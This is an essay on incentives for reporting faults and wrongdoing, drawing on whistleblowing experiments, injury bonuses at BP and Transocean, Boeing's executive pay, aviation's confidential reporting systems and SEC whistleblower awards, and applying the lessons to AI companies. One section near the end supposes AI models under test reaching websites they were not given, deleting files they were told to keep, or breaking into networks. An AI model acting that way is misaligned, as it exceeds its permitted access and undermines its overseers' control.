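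Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, varied who was to blame for a problem and how urgent it was. They conclude that people can be more willing to report a problem to their own management when an outside vendor caused it, as long as the vendor can't hide it from the client entirely. They also suggest that managers may hear about more problems if they stress how little time remains to correct defects before delivery.

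The effect of blame fits Levitt and Snyder's argument that auditors report freely because they had no part in the project. An AI engineer who traces a fault to purchased training data embarrasses nobody she works with, so she may report it more readily than a fault in her own team's code. If so, suppliers' faults will be overrepresented in a company's records. The finding on urgency is more surprising, since bad news is least welcome just before a deadline. It suggests that managers should tell staff how long a fault will remain fixable, as well as when the model has to ship.

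*Organizational Silence and Whistle-Blowing on IT Projects* (2009) reports a role-playing experiment on why staff keep quiet. Company policies, managers' habits, and demographic differences between staff and top managers all contributed to a climate of silence. These factors affected willingness to report, partly through that climate and partly directly. A cash reward for reporting would leave most of them in place.

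The effects that *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* calls significant are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could be small or large. Participants in a role-play also don't risk their jobs. In real projects, people who report bad news often lose face and sometimes end up unemployed, according to *Reporting bad news on software projects*. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, cite earlier research in which people's stated intention to report was only weakly related to whether they did.

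Role-plays are therefore a poor guide to how many engineers would speak up. They are better at showing which details of a situation make speaking up easier, but even those findings may not hold in a real office. If an engineer is sure that her manager will force her out for speaking up, it may not matter whether a vendor caused the fault or how much time is left to fix it.

### Paying people to report

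In *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel used survey experiments, which measure what people say they would do, to compare four ways of getting people to report illegal acts: rewards, liability for keeping silent, a duty to report and protection from retaliation. Schmolke and Utikal tested all of these except protection in a laboratory, where participants made actual decisions about money. One player could raise his own profit at the expense of others, and players who learned of it could inform an authority with the power to punish him. Rewards, fines for silence and even a plain instruction to report all increased reporting, and fines worked best.

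One likely reason is that people mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining the same amount. But experimenters know exactly who saw the misconduct. Schmolke and Utikal warn that a fine may be an empty threat elsewhere, because an authority that lacks information doesn't know who has it. A reward can bring forward people nobody suspected of knowing anything. An AI company could sometimes use its access logs to find out who had seen a fault, but punishing silence has another drawback. An engineer who has hesitated for a week would have to admit the delay when she reported the fault, so she may decide never to report it.

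Schmolke and Utikal also found that players were more likely to report misconduct if it hurt them than if it didn't affect them or they profited from it. This is discouraging for AI companies, because an engineer with shares profits from a successful launch, while strangers may suffer from any faults in the system. But telling engineers to report misconduct costs almost nothing, and a company could write that duty into its code of conduct before it considers paying anyone to report.

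Rewards for some whistleblower reports can discourage others. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, which describes an experiment by Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, concludes that financial incentives can discourage whistleblowers in certain contexts. ASIS's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) explains that, in theory, a large reward can lead someone to think about money instead of duty, so she may be less likely to report when her case doesn't qualify for an award. Any programme that sets a minimum will exclude some cases. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers only when the resulting penalties exceed $1 million.

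If an AI company pays $10,000 for a report of a severe fault and nothing for a minor one, it may hear about fewer minor faults than before, even though a minor fault can be the first sign of a severe one. The company could instead publicly credit every report made in good faith, which would remove the cut-off without putting a low price on minor faults.

An experiment by Butler and colleagues suggests that public credit might even make a cash reward more effective. They recruited 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and assigned some to firms of one manager and two employees and others to play the public. The manager could break the law to earn more money for everyone in the firm, at a cost to each member of the public. Each employee had to say in advance whether she would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost her $2.50, and in the sessions with a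 reward she also received $5.

The researchers varied two other things. In some sessions the public knew that lawbreaking cost them money, and in some they could send a reporter a smiling or frowning face. These shares of employees chose to report:

| What the public knew and could do | No reward | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unaware of the harm, could not send faces | 19% | 59% |
| Unaware of the harm, could send faces | 9% | 40% |
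| Aware of the harm, could not send faces | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of the harm, could send faces | 18% | 57% |

Butler and colleagues found that payment made public approval more effective. They had expected the opposite, because observers might see a paid reporter as greedy. Where the public knew of the harm, the chance of a smiling face had no effect on reporting among unpaid employees but raised it by 36 percentage points among paid ones. Payment affected reporting except where the public knew of the harm but couldn't respond. Butler and colleagues speculate that visible harm gave employees a moral reason to report, which payment weakened. Each percentage is based on only 20 to 34 employees, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

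These results are hard to apply to a career because so little money was at stake. A student who reported her manager for the reward came out $2.50 ahead, even if others disapproved. If an engineer has $300,000 in unvested equity and sees a 10 percent chance of losing her job for reporting a fault, her expected loss is $30,000, and a $5,000 reward covers only a sixth of it. The students' sessions also lasted at most 90 minutes, and they never had to work with the manager again. Most of them never had to carry out their choice, because only about 8 percent of managers broke the law.

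### When a report can hurt a colleague

*Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2021) describes an experiment with people who had to keep working together. In a confidential phone survey, Fiorin asked 2,040 employees at 151 Afghan schools which of their colleagues had been absent from work. He offered a random half of them money for each absent colleague they named. He also told some employees that the education ministry might see their reports and punish the absentees, and promised others that only researchers would see the reports. The table shows how many employees reported at least one recent absence.

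| Who would see the report | No payment | Payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possibly the ministry, which might punish the absentee | 15% | 10% |
| Only the researchers | 6% | 12% |

Fiorin found that payment reduced reporting by a third when a report could hurt a colleague, while the same payment nearly doubled reporting when a report was harmless. The increase led Fiorin to rule out the possibility, raised by Gneezy and Rustichini's work on small payments, that the sum was too low. In a later survey, 42 percent of respondents thought it wrong to report a colleague without payment, and 69 percent objected to doing it for money. Payment reduced reporting only in schools where most staff objected to being paid to report. Paid reports were no less accurate than unpaid ones.

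The difference from the students' behaviour is probably due to who is hurt by the report. Butler's employees reported a stranger who had power over them and had taken money from others, while Fiorin's reported equals in small, close communities. Reporting a fault in an AI model can resemble either case. A payment for reporting that senior managers ignored a failed safety test might work well, but a payment for reporting a teammate's careless code could make the reporter feel like an informer.

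Promising that nobody will suffer for the fault could remedy this, but it could also discourage reporting. In Fiorin's experiment, unpaid reporting fell from 15 to 6 percent when reports could not lead to punishment. But those reports could not lead to anything else either, because the ministry would never see them. Many employees who approved of reporting said they felt responsible for fighting absenteeism and corruption, so a report with no consequences may have seemed pointless. An AI company can promise that a report will lead to a repair and not to a reprimand. Fiorin did not test that combination, and it might well do better than either of the conditions he tested.

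A reward can also benefit others instead of the whistleblower. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that these prosocial rewards made reporting more likely than no reward did and motivated people no less than cash. Some weak evidence suggested that they worked by making the report seem more moral. An engineer who would feel uneasy about profiting from a teammate's mistake may find a donation in her name easier to accept than a bonus.

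Fiorin promised to keep reporters' identities confidential, but three-quarters of the employees still thought they might face problems for reporting an absence. Formal anonymity does little to protect a reporter when only a few colleagues could have known about the absence. Employees who expected repercussions were about 8 percentage points less likely to report than those who didn't, a larger difference than the payment produced in either direction. Fiorin didn't randomly assign fear, so the fearful employees may have differed in other ways, but employers still have good reason to address retaliation before spending money on rewards.

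## Injury bonuses and protected reporting in industry, aviation and hospitals

Fiorin's school employees had only a few questions to answer and small sums to gain. Factory and refinery workers have faced stronger versions of the same pressures for decades. Some employers pay a crew for going a year without an injury, which gives every member a reason to hide an injury. Aviation authorities have tried the opposite policy of protecting people who report their own mistakes.

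### How an injury-free bonus works

Suppose each member of a crew of 20 will get $500 at the end of the year if nobody reports an injury. In November, one of them sprains her wrist at work. If she reports it, she loses $500 and her colleagues lose $9,500 between them. She can avoid this by strapping up the wrist and saying she hurt it at home.

The bonus gives her much less reason to prevent the sprain than to hide it. Suppose everyone on the crew has a 2 percent chance of injury in a year, and she could halve hers by working more carefully. That would raise her expected bonus by about $3.40. A 1 percentage point drop in her risk would be worth $5 if the bonus depended only on her, but there is a one-in-three chance that a colleague's injury will cost her the bonus anyway. If she is hurt and the crew has no other injuries on record, she keeps the full $500 by not reporting hers.

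A larger crew weakens the incentive to take care, as Holmstrom's theory of teams predicts, and increases the pressure to hide an injury. With 100 members, somebody will probably get hurt whatever she does, so her own care is worth only about 70 cents. But if no injury has been recorded by November, her report would cost her colleagues $49,500.

Workers can hide a sprain more easily than a broken leg. If a plant has become safer, serious injuries should fall along with minor ones. If only the minor ones fall after a bonus begins, managers should suspect that workers are hiding them.

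### How much do workers hide?

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, distinguishes rate-based programmes, which reward low injury rates, from behaviour-based ones, which reward actions such as suggesting improvements or reporting a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but didn't). GAO estimated that in 2010, 22 percent of US manufacturers had rate-based programmes and 14 percent had behaviour-based ones. Nearly three-quarters of the rate-based programmes rewarded workers for having no reported injuries.

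Customers may unintentionally encourage these programmes. Among manufacturers doing contract work, 38 percent of those asked for their injury rates by potential customers had a rate-based programme, compared with 13 percent of the rest.

GAO found little direct evidence that injury bonuses reduce reporting. Only two of the 26 studies it reviewed tested this, and neither found an effect. One surveyed nurses about reporting in workplaces with rate-based programmes, and the other looked at behaviour-based programmes. Both relied on workers' impressions, which may be wrong. Three other studies found that incentive programmes reduced injuries, but they didn't measure how much of the reduction came from workers hiding injuries.

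Several of the experts GAO interviewed thought that programmes that reward low injury rates could discourage reporting, especially when the reward is large, the injury is easy to hide and a whole team would lose the money. They said the effect is hard to measure because researchers can't see workers' medical records to identify those who didn't report their injuries.

Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared medical records from an insurance programme covering 38 construction contractors with the injuries those firms had reported to the government. Firms where workers rated management's commitment to safety poorly had left out 81 percent of the injuries they should have reported, compared with 47 percent at firms with better ratings. This shows that official counts can miss most injuries, but it doesn't isolate the effect of bonuses, and managers may have known about some of the missing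 injuries and failed to record them.

GAO concluded that how employers manage safety influences reporting more than any one programme does. Three of the four studies it found on safety culture and reporting concluded that a good culture made people more likely to report. There is still strong reason to expect crews to hide some injuries when reporting them could lose the crew a bonus, but the size of the effect is unknown.

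### The US rule on injury bonuses

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, has long preferred rewards for taking part in safety work. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists agency suggestions such as T-shirts for members of safety committees and modest rewards for ideas. In 2011 OSHA banned programmes that reward low injury rates at sites in its scheme for employers with exemplary safety systems. According to the US Government Accountability Office, officials in one region estimated that almost 20 percent of their participating sites broke the new policy.

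In May 2016 OSHA issued a rule that barred all employers from retaliating against workers for reporting injuries. The rule didn't mention bonuses, but its preamble did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018), a law firm's note to employers, describes the preamble as treating incentive programmes as generally suspect. An employer that withheld the crew's $10,000 after a report could therefore expect trouble from OSHA.

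OSHA relaxed this position in October 2018. In a memo to the agency's regional offices, *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, Stille (2018) wrote that the rule does not prohibit such programmes. An employer may withhold a bonus after an injury report if it has taken adequate precautions to ensure that workers feel free to report. Telling workers they won't face retaliation may not be enough. Stille suggested also rewarding people who identify unsafe conditions, training staff in their right to report, and checking how willing they are to do so.

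Stille's 2018 memo appears to remain OSHA's position. A compliance service carried it on a page dated May 2026, although OSHA may have issued newer guidance. The suggested check is useful because it makes the employer look at the reporting rate as well as the injury count. But the precautions leave the $500 at stake, and a worker who knows her legal rights may still not want to cost 19 colleagues their bonuses.

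### Low injury rates at Texas City

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. GAO reports that the refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury and illness rates. After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five US refineries.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as slips and falls, which usually hurt one person. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions through inspection, maintenance and good design. Installing handrails reduces falls but doesn't stop pipes from corroding. BP mistook its greatly improved personal injury rates for evidence that its refineries were under control.

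BP's pay system had the same flaw. Managers' bonuses depended mainly on annual performance contracts, which focused on results that BP could measure within a year, such as profit, production and injury rates. Through 2005, the only safety indicators in the refineries' business plans were two measures of personal injuries. Neither the contracts nor the bonus schemes contained a target for process safety.

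A refinery manager under this system who postponed an inspection of old pipes would save money that counted towards his bonus, while the injury rate would probably stay the same. The panel noted that such a cut might have no visible effect for years. After incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, a company task force had already found that "cost pressures inhibited staff from asking the right questions; eventually staff stopped asking."

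BP's case shows that a company can reward safety every year without rewarding the kind that prevents explosions. It doesn't prove that the bonuses caused the explosion. The panel lacked enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety spending to save money, and it found several other weaknesses, including unclear responsibilities and excessive overtime.

The panel also surveyed refinery staff. This table gives the percentage who answered favourably:

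| Refinery | The culture encourages raising process safety concerns | Workers do bother to report minor process incidents | Short-term financial goals don't compromise process safety |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cherry Point | 95% | 77% | 83% |
| Whiting | 87% | 62% | 69% |
| Carson | 86% | 54% | 80% |
| Texas City | 72% | 47% | 56% |
| Toledo | 67% | 56% | 54% |

Encouraging workers to raise concerns evidently wasn't enough to get minor incidents reported. At Carson, 86 percent thought that the refinery encouraged people to raise concerns, but only 54 percent believed that workers bothered to report minor incidents. Cherry Point, which did best, gave a safety committee of 60 volunteers one full day a month and a budget of $500,000, later raised to $750,000. Its workforce was also unusually stable and close-knit, so its results can't be credited to the committee alone. The panel did its review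 in 2006, and the explosion may have affected the answers at Texas City.

After the accident, BP dismissed three hourly workers and three low-level supervisors. The chief executive's bonus fell by 40 percent in a year of record profits, and the panel inferred that the accident was at least part of the reason. Bonuses for senior refining executives averaged 13 percent less than those of their peers elsewhere in BP. The panel couldn't conclude from this that BP had held senior refining managers accountable. Other workers could see that the people dismissed had been close to the accident and had no part in designing the pay system.

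The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP's senior executives to improve incident reporting and adopt new safety indicators. BP later began adding process safety measures to its performance contracts. This closes an obvious gap, but the new measures also need protection from manipulation. For example, a manager can clear a backlog of overdue inspections by doing them quickly and badly.

### Transocean's safety bonus in 2010

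Transocean owned and operated the *Deepwater Horizon*, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. The explosion killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees, and oil flowed from the well for months. Transocean later told shareholders that, by its own statistical measures, 2010 had been the best year for safety in the company's history.

In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Transocean (2011) explained how this was possible. Safety determined a quarter of executives' annual bonuses, split equally between two measures. One was the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. The other was the sum of scores given to each incident for how badly it could have turned out, adjusted for hours worked.

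| Measure | Target | Result | Payout under the formula |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recordable incident rate | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% |
| Potential severity rate | 38.0 | 35.4 | 134.8% |
| Both together | | | 115% |

By formula, then, executives had earned more than their full target bonus for safety in the year of the explosion.

The way the two measures are calculated helps to explain this. Suppose a company's staff work 40 million hours in a year. Nine deaths would add only 0.045 to its incident rate, because a death counts the same as an injury that needs medical treatment beyond first aid. The severity measure gives deaths more weight, but its highest score is 30, only twice the score for an injury that keeps someone off work for more than six months. Nine deaths scored at 30 each would add 1.35 to the severity rate, less than 4 percent of Transocean's target. A small reduction in ordinary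 accidents across the fleet could offset that increase.

Scoring potential harm was sensible because it gives weight to near misses. But the local manager assigned each incident's first score. Although the company reviewed these scores, the manager had a reason to keep them low if his own bonus depended on the same measure.

At the chief executive's suggestion, Transocean's directors departed from the formula and paid nothing for the incident rate, which reduced the safety payout from 115 to 67.4 percent of target. Executives' total bonuses came to 44.8 percent of target, and safety accounted for more than a third of that. The year before, the directors had cancelled the entire bonus after deaths in four regions, but in 2010 they gave executives credit for managing the crisis. Dittrick reported in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* that, after press coverage of the bonuses,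 senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

If directors can override a bonus formula, they can correct an absurd result, but executives then find it harder to predict how much pay they would lose after a disaster. A rule announced in advance, such as no safety bonus after any work-related death, would be clearer. But it would give managers more reason to dispute whether a death was work-related, and executives would still receive their full safety bonus after a near miss that could have killed a hundred people.

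### Boeing's changes to executive pay

Boeing has made several changes to pay since January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 Max in flight. That March it told staff in its commercial aircraft division that safety and quality would determine 60 percent of their annual bonuses. It also added a safety condition to senior executives' long-term share awards. According to *Share-Based Compensation and Other Compensation Arrangements*, a note in Boeing's accounts, the 2024 awards depend on three years of free cash flow, with a "product safety downward modifier" that can reduce the payout. The charter of Boeing's compensation committee also requires its members to consult the board's aerospace safety committee on the safety part of executives' performance reviews.

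In 2025 Boeing replaced its separate divisional scores with a single score for its top executives and more than 100,000 other employees. According to the company's *2026 Investor Update* (2026), financial results now determine 80 percent of that score. Safety shares the other 20 percent with "execution", which includes progress on the business plan. For staff in the commercial division, the formula therefore gives safety much less weight than in 2024.

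Boeing's results for 2025 show how little the safety component matters in a good financial year:

| Component | Weight at target | Points earned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Free cash flow | 40 | 76 |
| Core earnings per share | 20 | 0 |
| Revenue | 20 | 40 |
| Safety and execution | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 131 |

Boeing missed its combined target for safety and execution, but staff still received 131 percent of the target score before any adjustment for individual performance. If they had scored zero for safety and execution, the total would have been 116 percent. Boeing doesn't score the two separately, and several of the failures it lists concern certification delays, so the 15-point difference is weak evidence about safety alone.

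Boeing reports that it cut rework on its 737 and 787 aircraft by 30 percent in 2025, and that it has cut unfinished work on 737s leaving the factory by 75 percent since March 2024. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, agreed in late 2025 to raise the limit on 737 Max production. But Boeing also retrained mechanics, simplified instructions and added inspections at a major supplier, all while the FAA was watching it closely. Pay may have helped, but its effect can't be separated from these other changes using Boeing's figures. Boeing also counts employee injuries among its safety measures, but injury counts are a poor guide to whether an aircraft is faulty, just as they were a poor guide to the risk of a refinery explosion.

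### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no such power, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 with FAA funding. A report goes through these steps:

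1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of a mistake or hazard.
2. NASA's analysts check whether it describes an accident or a crime. If so, they pass it to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.
3. For all other reports, the analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details and return a dated slip that proves when the person reported.
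4. The analysts can send an alert about an urgent hazard to the FAA or others who can fix it. They also add many of the anonymous reports to a public database.
5. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way and opens a case, the reporter can produce the slip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence.

The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that show a lack of competence or qualifications. The reporter must have sent the report within 10 days and must not have had another FAA violation in the past five years. The FAA's promise doesn't bind airlines, which may discipline their own staff.

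Reporting a mistake can protect a pilot from a penalty. Suppose she flew at the wrong altitude, there is a 5 percent chance that the FAA will pursue the case, and a suspension would cost her $15,000. Spending half an hour on a report then saves her $750 on average. She has no comparable reason to report an error that only she could know about, so the database probably overrepresents mistakes that radar can detect. NASA warns that its voluntary reports can't show how often a type of event occurs.

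Protecting pilots who report their own violations largely avoids a problem in Levitt and Snyder's model, where paying people for warnings weakens their reason to prevent failure. A pilot who reports a violation still gets it on her record and may have no protection next time, so she is better off avoiding violations.

### Denmark's change in the law

Danish air traffic controllers used to risk prosecution if they reported their own errors. In 2001 Denmark introduced a confidential system that protected them from punishment if they reported promptly, with exceptions for accidents, sabotage and gross negligence. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it.

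Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose 65-fold in a year. Danish airspace can't have become that much more dangerous, so nearly all the increase must have come from controllers reporting a larger share of incidents. Reports of aircraft that had come closer together than the rules allow rose only from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, so most of the new reports concerned less serious events, which controllers had previously had little reason to mention.

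The law also made reporting compulsory and punished people who didn't report, so we can't attribute the increase in reporting to protection alone. Schmolke and Utikal found in a laboratory experiment that fines for silence increased reporting, and in Denmark the duty may have given controllers a way to justify their reports to colleagues. The two measures probably work better together, because without protection the duty would have required controllers to incriminate themselves, as the old system did.

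### What Edmondson's observer found

Hospitals provide some evidence that a manager can change reporting without a new law. Edmondson found that better-led nursing units had more detected drug errors, and concluded that this was because their staff felt freer to report them. She had formed this explanation after seeing the figures, so a second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the results of her staff survey, observed the units and interviewed their staff. He ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors.

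This makes Edmondson's explanation more convincing than the correlation alone, because the observer could not have fitted his judgement to the error rates. The sample is very small, but the finding suggests that a formal promise of protection won't do much where the immediate manager humiliates people for their mistakes.

### From reports to repairs

Critics of reporting schemes object that a hospital or airline can collect thousands of reports and fix nothing. Macrae (2016) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that health care copied aviation's habit of collecting reports but paid too little attention to investigating them. The inspectors' figures on US hospitals fit his criticism, since the hospitals carried out few investigations, though most of those led to a change. Adding investigators at those hospitals might have achieved more than another campaign for reports.

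The Baker panel found a similar weakness at BP's refineries. BP often corrected problems promptly but sometimes failed to follow them through to completion. Auditors found the same faults again on later visits, especially overdue inspections and tests of equipment. The panel concluded that BP was probably treating symptoms without finding their causes.

Unrepaired faults can also reduce future reporting. Many workers at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting told the panel that lower-level managers ignored or played down their concerns, which the panel thought discouraged reporting. At Carson, by contrast, workers described stopping unsafe jobs with management's full support. Boeing says it has changed its internal reporting system to keep employees informed about what happens to their reports. This costs little and lets employees notice when nothing has happened.

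It is harder to show that reporting schemes prevent accidents. NASA can warn the FAA about a confusing runway sign, but it can't order anyone to replace the sign. American pilots all gained access to the system at about the same time, so researchers can't compare them with similar pilots who lacked it, and aircraft, training and radar improved over the same decades. The evidence that protection increases reporting is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces crashes. Thousands of detailed accounts of near misses have probably prevented some accidents, but an organisation that wants this benefit has to pay people to act on the reports.

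### Near misses in AI development

AI companies have many near misses to learn from. A model under test may try to reach a website it doesn't need or delete a file it was told to keep, and the logs usually record the attempt. An unreported event is therefore much easier to find than a sprained wrist that a worker hides.

But a company could repeat BP's mistake with those logs. A chatbot's rate of offensive answers is easy to measure and improve, like a refinery's rate of slips and falls, but it is weak evidence of whether an AI agent would break into another company's network. If a bonus depends on the rate of offensive answers, engineers may neglect the risk of a break-in with a clear conscience, because their safety figures look excellent. If the bonus instead depends on having no serious incidents, a team about to launch is in the same position as the crew of 20 in November.

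Aviation's reporting scheme would be harder to copy. Air traffic controllers have fixed minimum distances between aircraft, so they can usually agree when two have come too close. AI engineers have no equally settled definition of a near miss. They could count every action that exceeds the permissions a model was given, even if it does no harm. That would produce thousands of trivial reports, so someone would have to rank them by the harm they could have caused. Transocean tried to do this with its severity score, but an AI company would need a scale that extends far beyond a single death, and a scorer whose bonus doesn't depend on the result.

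An outside recipient for reports matters because a warning kept inside one company, as United's was, can't protect another company's flights, such as TWA's. Two AI companies may train their agents in similar ways and find the same fault, but each has commercial reasons to keep its test results private. NASA could reassure pilots because it neither employed nor punished them. A body that collected reports from AI engineers would need similar independence, and enough technical skill to remove trade secrets while keeping the details that make a report useful.

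Immunity is the hardest part of aviation's reporting system to transfer to AI development. The FAA's promise of immunity is valuable to pilots because the FAA can take away their licences. AI engineers generally have no licence to lose, and they are more likely to fear a bad performance rating or dismissal before their shares vest. Few of them worry about punishment by a regulator, so a useful promise has to come from their employer, or from a law that restricts what the employer can do.

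Some software teams hold blameless reviews, which look for the causes of a failure without punishing the person who triggered it. An AI company could promise the same protection to engineers who report their own mistakes in training or testing a model, and put that promise in writing before anything goes wrong. The promise would need exclusions like the FAA's. Otherwise an engineer could switch off a safeguard to meet a deadline, report it the same evening and claim protection.

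## Whistleblower laws, cash awards and company hotlines

An employer's promise not to punish people who report mistakes is least reliable when the employer is at fault. Managers who have misled customers or skipped a required test may want the engineer who noticed to keep quiet, and they control her pay. Many governments therefore forbid retaliation, and some also pay people who bring evidence to the authorities. Most research on these laws concerns fraud, because researchers can count lawsuits and fines.

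### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to establish who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. They started with investors' lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, dropped those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, and searched about 800 news articles per case to find whose actions had led to the exposure. For Enron, they credit a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower.

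Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, while auditors exposed 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. Few of these employees could expect a reward unless the victim was the government. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Such suits are most likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries.

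Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so Dyck and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. They found no evidence that employees were more likely to expose fraud in regulated industries generally. Employees did expose more fraud in companies with fewer layers of management, but allowing for this didn't shrink the gap. Awards also hadn't filled the courts with baseless claims, since weak suits were less common in health care than elsewhere. But the study includes only 27 cases exposed by employees, and it necessarily leaves out frauds that nobody exposed. Part of the gap could arise because auditors and journalists are worse at spotting fraud in hospitals.

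The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let employees of listed companies complain to OSHA about retaliation, but it offered no cash awards. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that it led more employees to expose fraud, although their data end two years after it passed. Employees had reason to doubt the protection, since OSHA found for the employee in 13 of the 361 complaints it resolved in the law's first three years. In the study, 14 of the 17 employees whose names became public said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

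### What larger awards do

A comparison between industries can't isolate the effect of money. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes closer by studying rulings from three federal appeals courts, in 1994, 2002 and 2007, that raised what a whistleblower could expect to win under the False Claims Act. One ruling, for example, allowed damages larger than those alleged in the original complaint. Each ruling bound only the trial courts in one region, so the researchers could compare the change in lawsuits there with the change elsewhere over the same period. Their data cover 5,138 lawsuits filed from 1994 to 2012.

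After a ruling, the affected courts received 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department, which decides whether to join each case, spent an average of 36.5 percent longer investigating them. The share of cases it joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that settled rose by 3 percent. If the larger awards had mainly attracted baseless claims, the department would probably have dropped more cases quickly.

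Dey and colleagues found no fall in lawsuits elsewhere, which suggests that the rulings did not simply lead whistleblowers with a choice of court to file in a different region. Cases that the Justice Department started without a whistleblower changed much less, so the results probably don't just reflect the department becoming keener to pursue fraud in the affected regions. There were only three rulings, and some other regional change could have coincided with one of them. Even so, this is the best evidence from a real programme that larger awards bring out useful information.

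### Whether an award covers the cost

Dey and colleagues also estimated how much income whistleblowers lose by matching them with people of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. In the long run, the whistleblowers' annual income was about $6,500 (8.6 percent) lower. By comparison, their expected award was about $140,000, the product of an 18.5 percent chance of a settlement, an average settlement of $3.8 million and a typical share of 20 percent.

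The loss may well be larger. Dey and colleagues couldn't see people's pay, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. A whistleblower who took a large pay cut but kept her house would appear to have lost nothing. The $140,000 is an average over many people who receive nothing and a few who receive a great deal, and successful whistleblowers wait about four years for the money.

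Such an award might barely cover an AI engineer's risk. Of the employees who complained internally before suing, 37 percent said the company had fired them. If an engineer with $300,000 in unvested equity faces the same risk, she would lose $111,000 in shares on average, before any loss of salary. That leaves $29,000 of a $140,000 award, which is poor compensation for a long lawsuit she will probably lose.

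### Weak claims and bypassed employers

Critics mainly object that awards attract weak claims and encourage employees to go to the authorities before their employer has had a chance to fix the problem. Mondaq's *New whistleblower rules encourage a nation of paid informants* raises the broader concern that payment distorts what people report and makes companies less open.

Award programmes receive many weak claims. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases above its $1 million threshold. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it received about 27,000 tips that year, about 12,000 of them from two people. It refused awards to 275 claimants and barred five from the programme, which it can do to anyone who files three or more frivolous award claims.

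An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), also raised the concern that awards attract meritless allegations, because only 30 percent of the False Claims Act cases in its sample had settled. This is compatible with their later results, because an award programme can attract many weak claims even if raising the award brings in extra claims that are no worse than the rest. The regulator still has to pay people to sort through all the claims.

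There is less support for the fear that awards lead employees to bypass their employers. More than half of the employees in Dey and colleagues' court records had told their company before suing. That share didn't fall when awards grew, and the estimates rule out a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points. Among the employees who had told their company, most said it ignored them, and only 6 percent said it opened an investigation. These accounts can't show how companies usually respond, because they come from people who were suing, and a company that fixed the problem might never have been sued.

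The SEC doesn't require whistleblowers to report to their employer first, but it may increase an award if they did, and it may reduce one if they undermined the company's reporting system. In 2025 it reduced no awards for that reason, but it reduced eight because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long. A smaller award penalizes delay less harshly than the fines for silence that Schmolke and Utikal tested, because someone who has hesitated still gains by coming forward.

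### Awards depend on enforcement

*SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) gives the SEC's totals for 2023 to 2025, and *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (Legal 500, 2026) gives the total for 2026. The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People paid | Average award |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
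| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

Average awards are a poor guide to what a whistleblower can expect. Wang, writing for a news site that favours whistleblower awards, calculated in August 2026 that three people had received nearly 90 percent of the money paid that year, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. The SEC received about 26,000 tips in 2026, but most awards relate to tips from earlier years, so dividing the year's awards by its tips doesn't give the odds of success.

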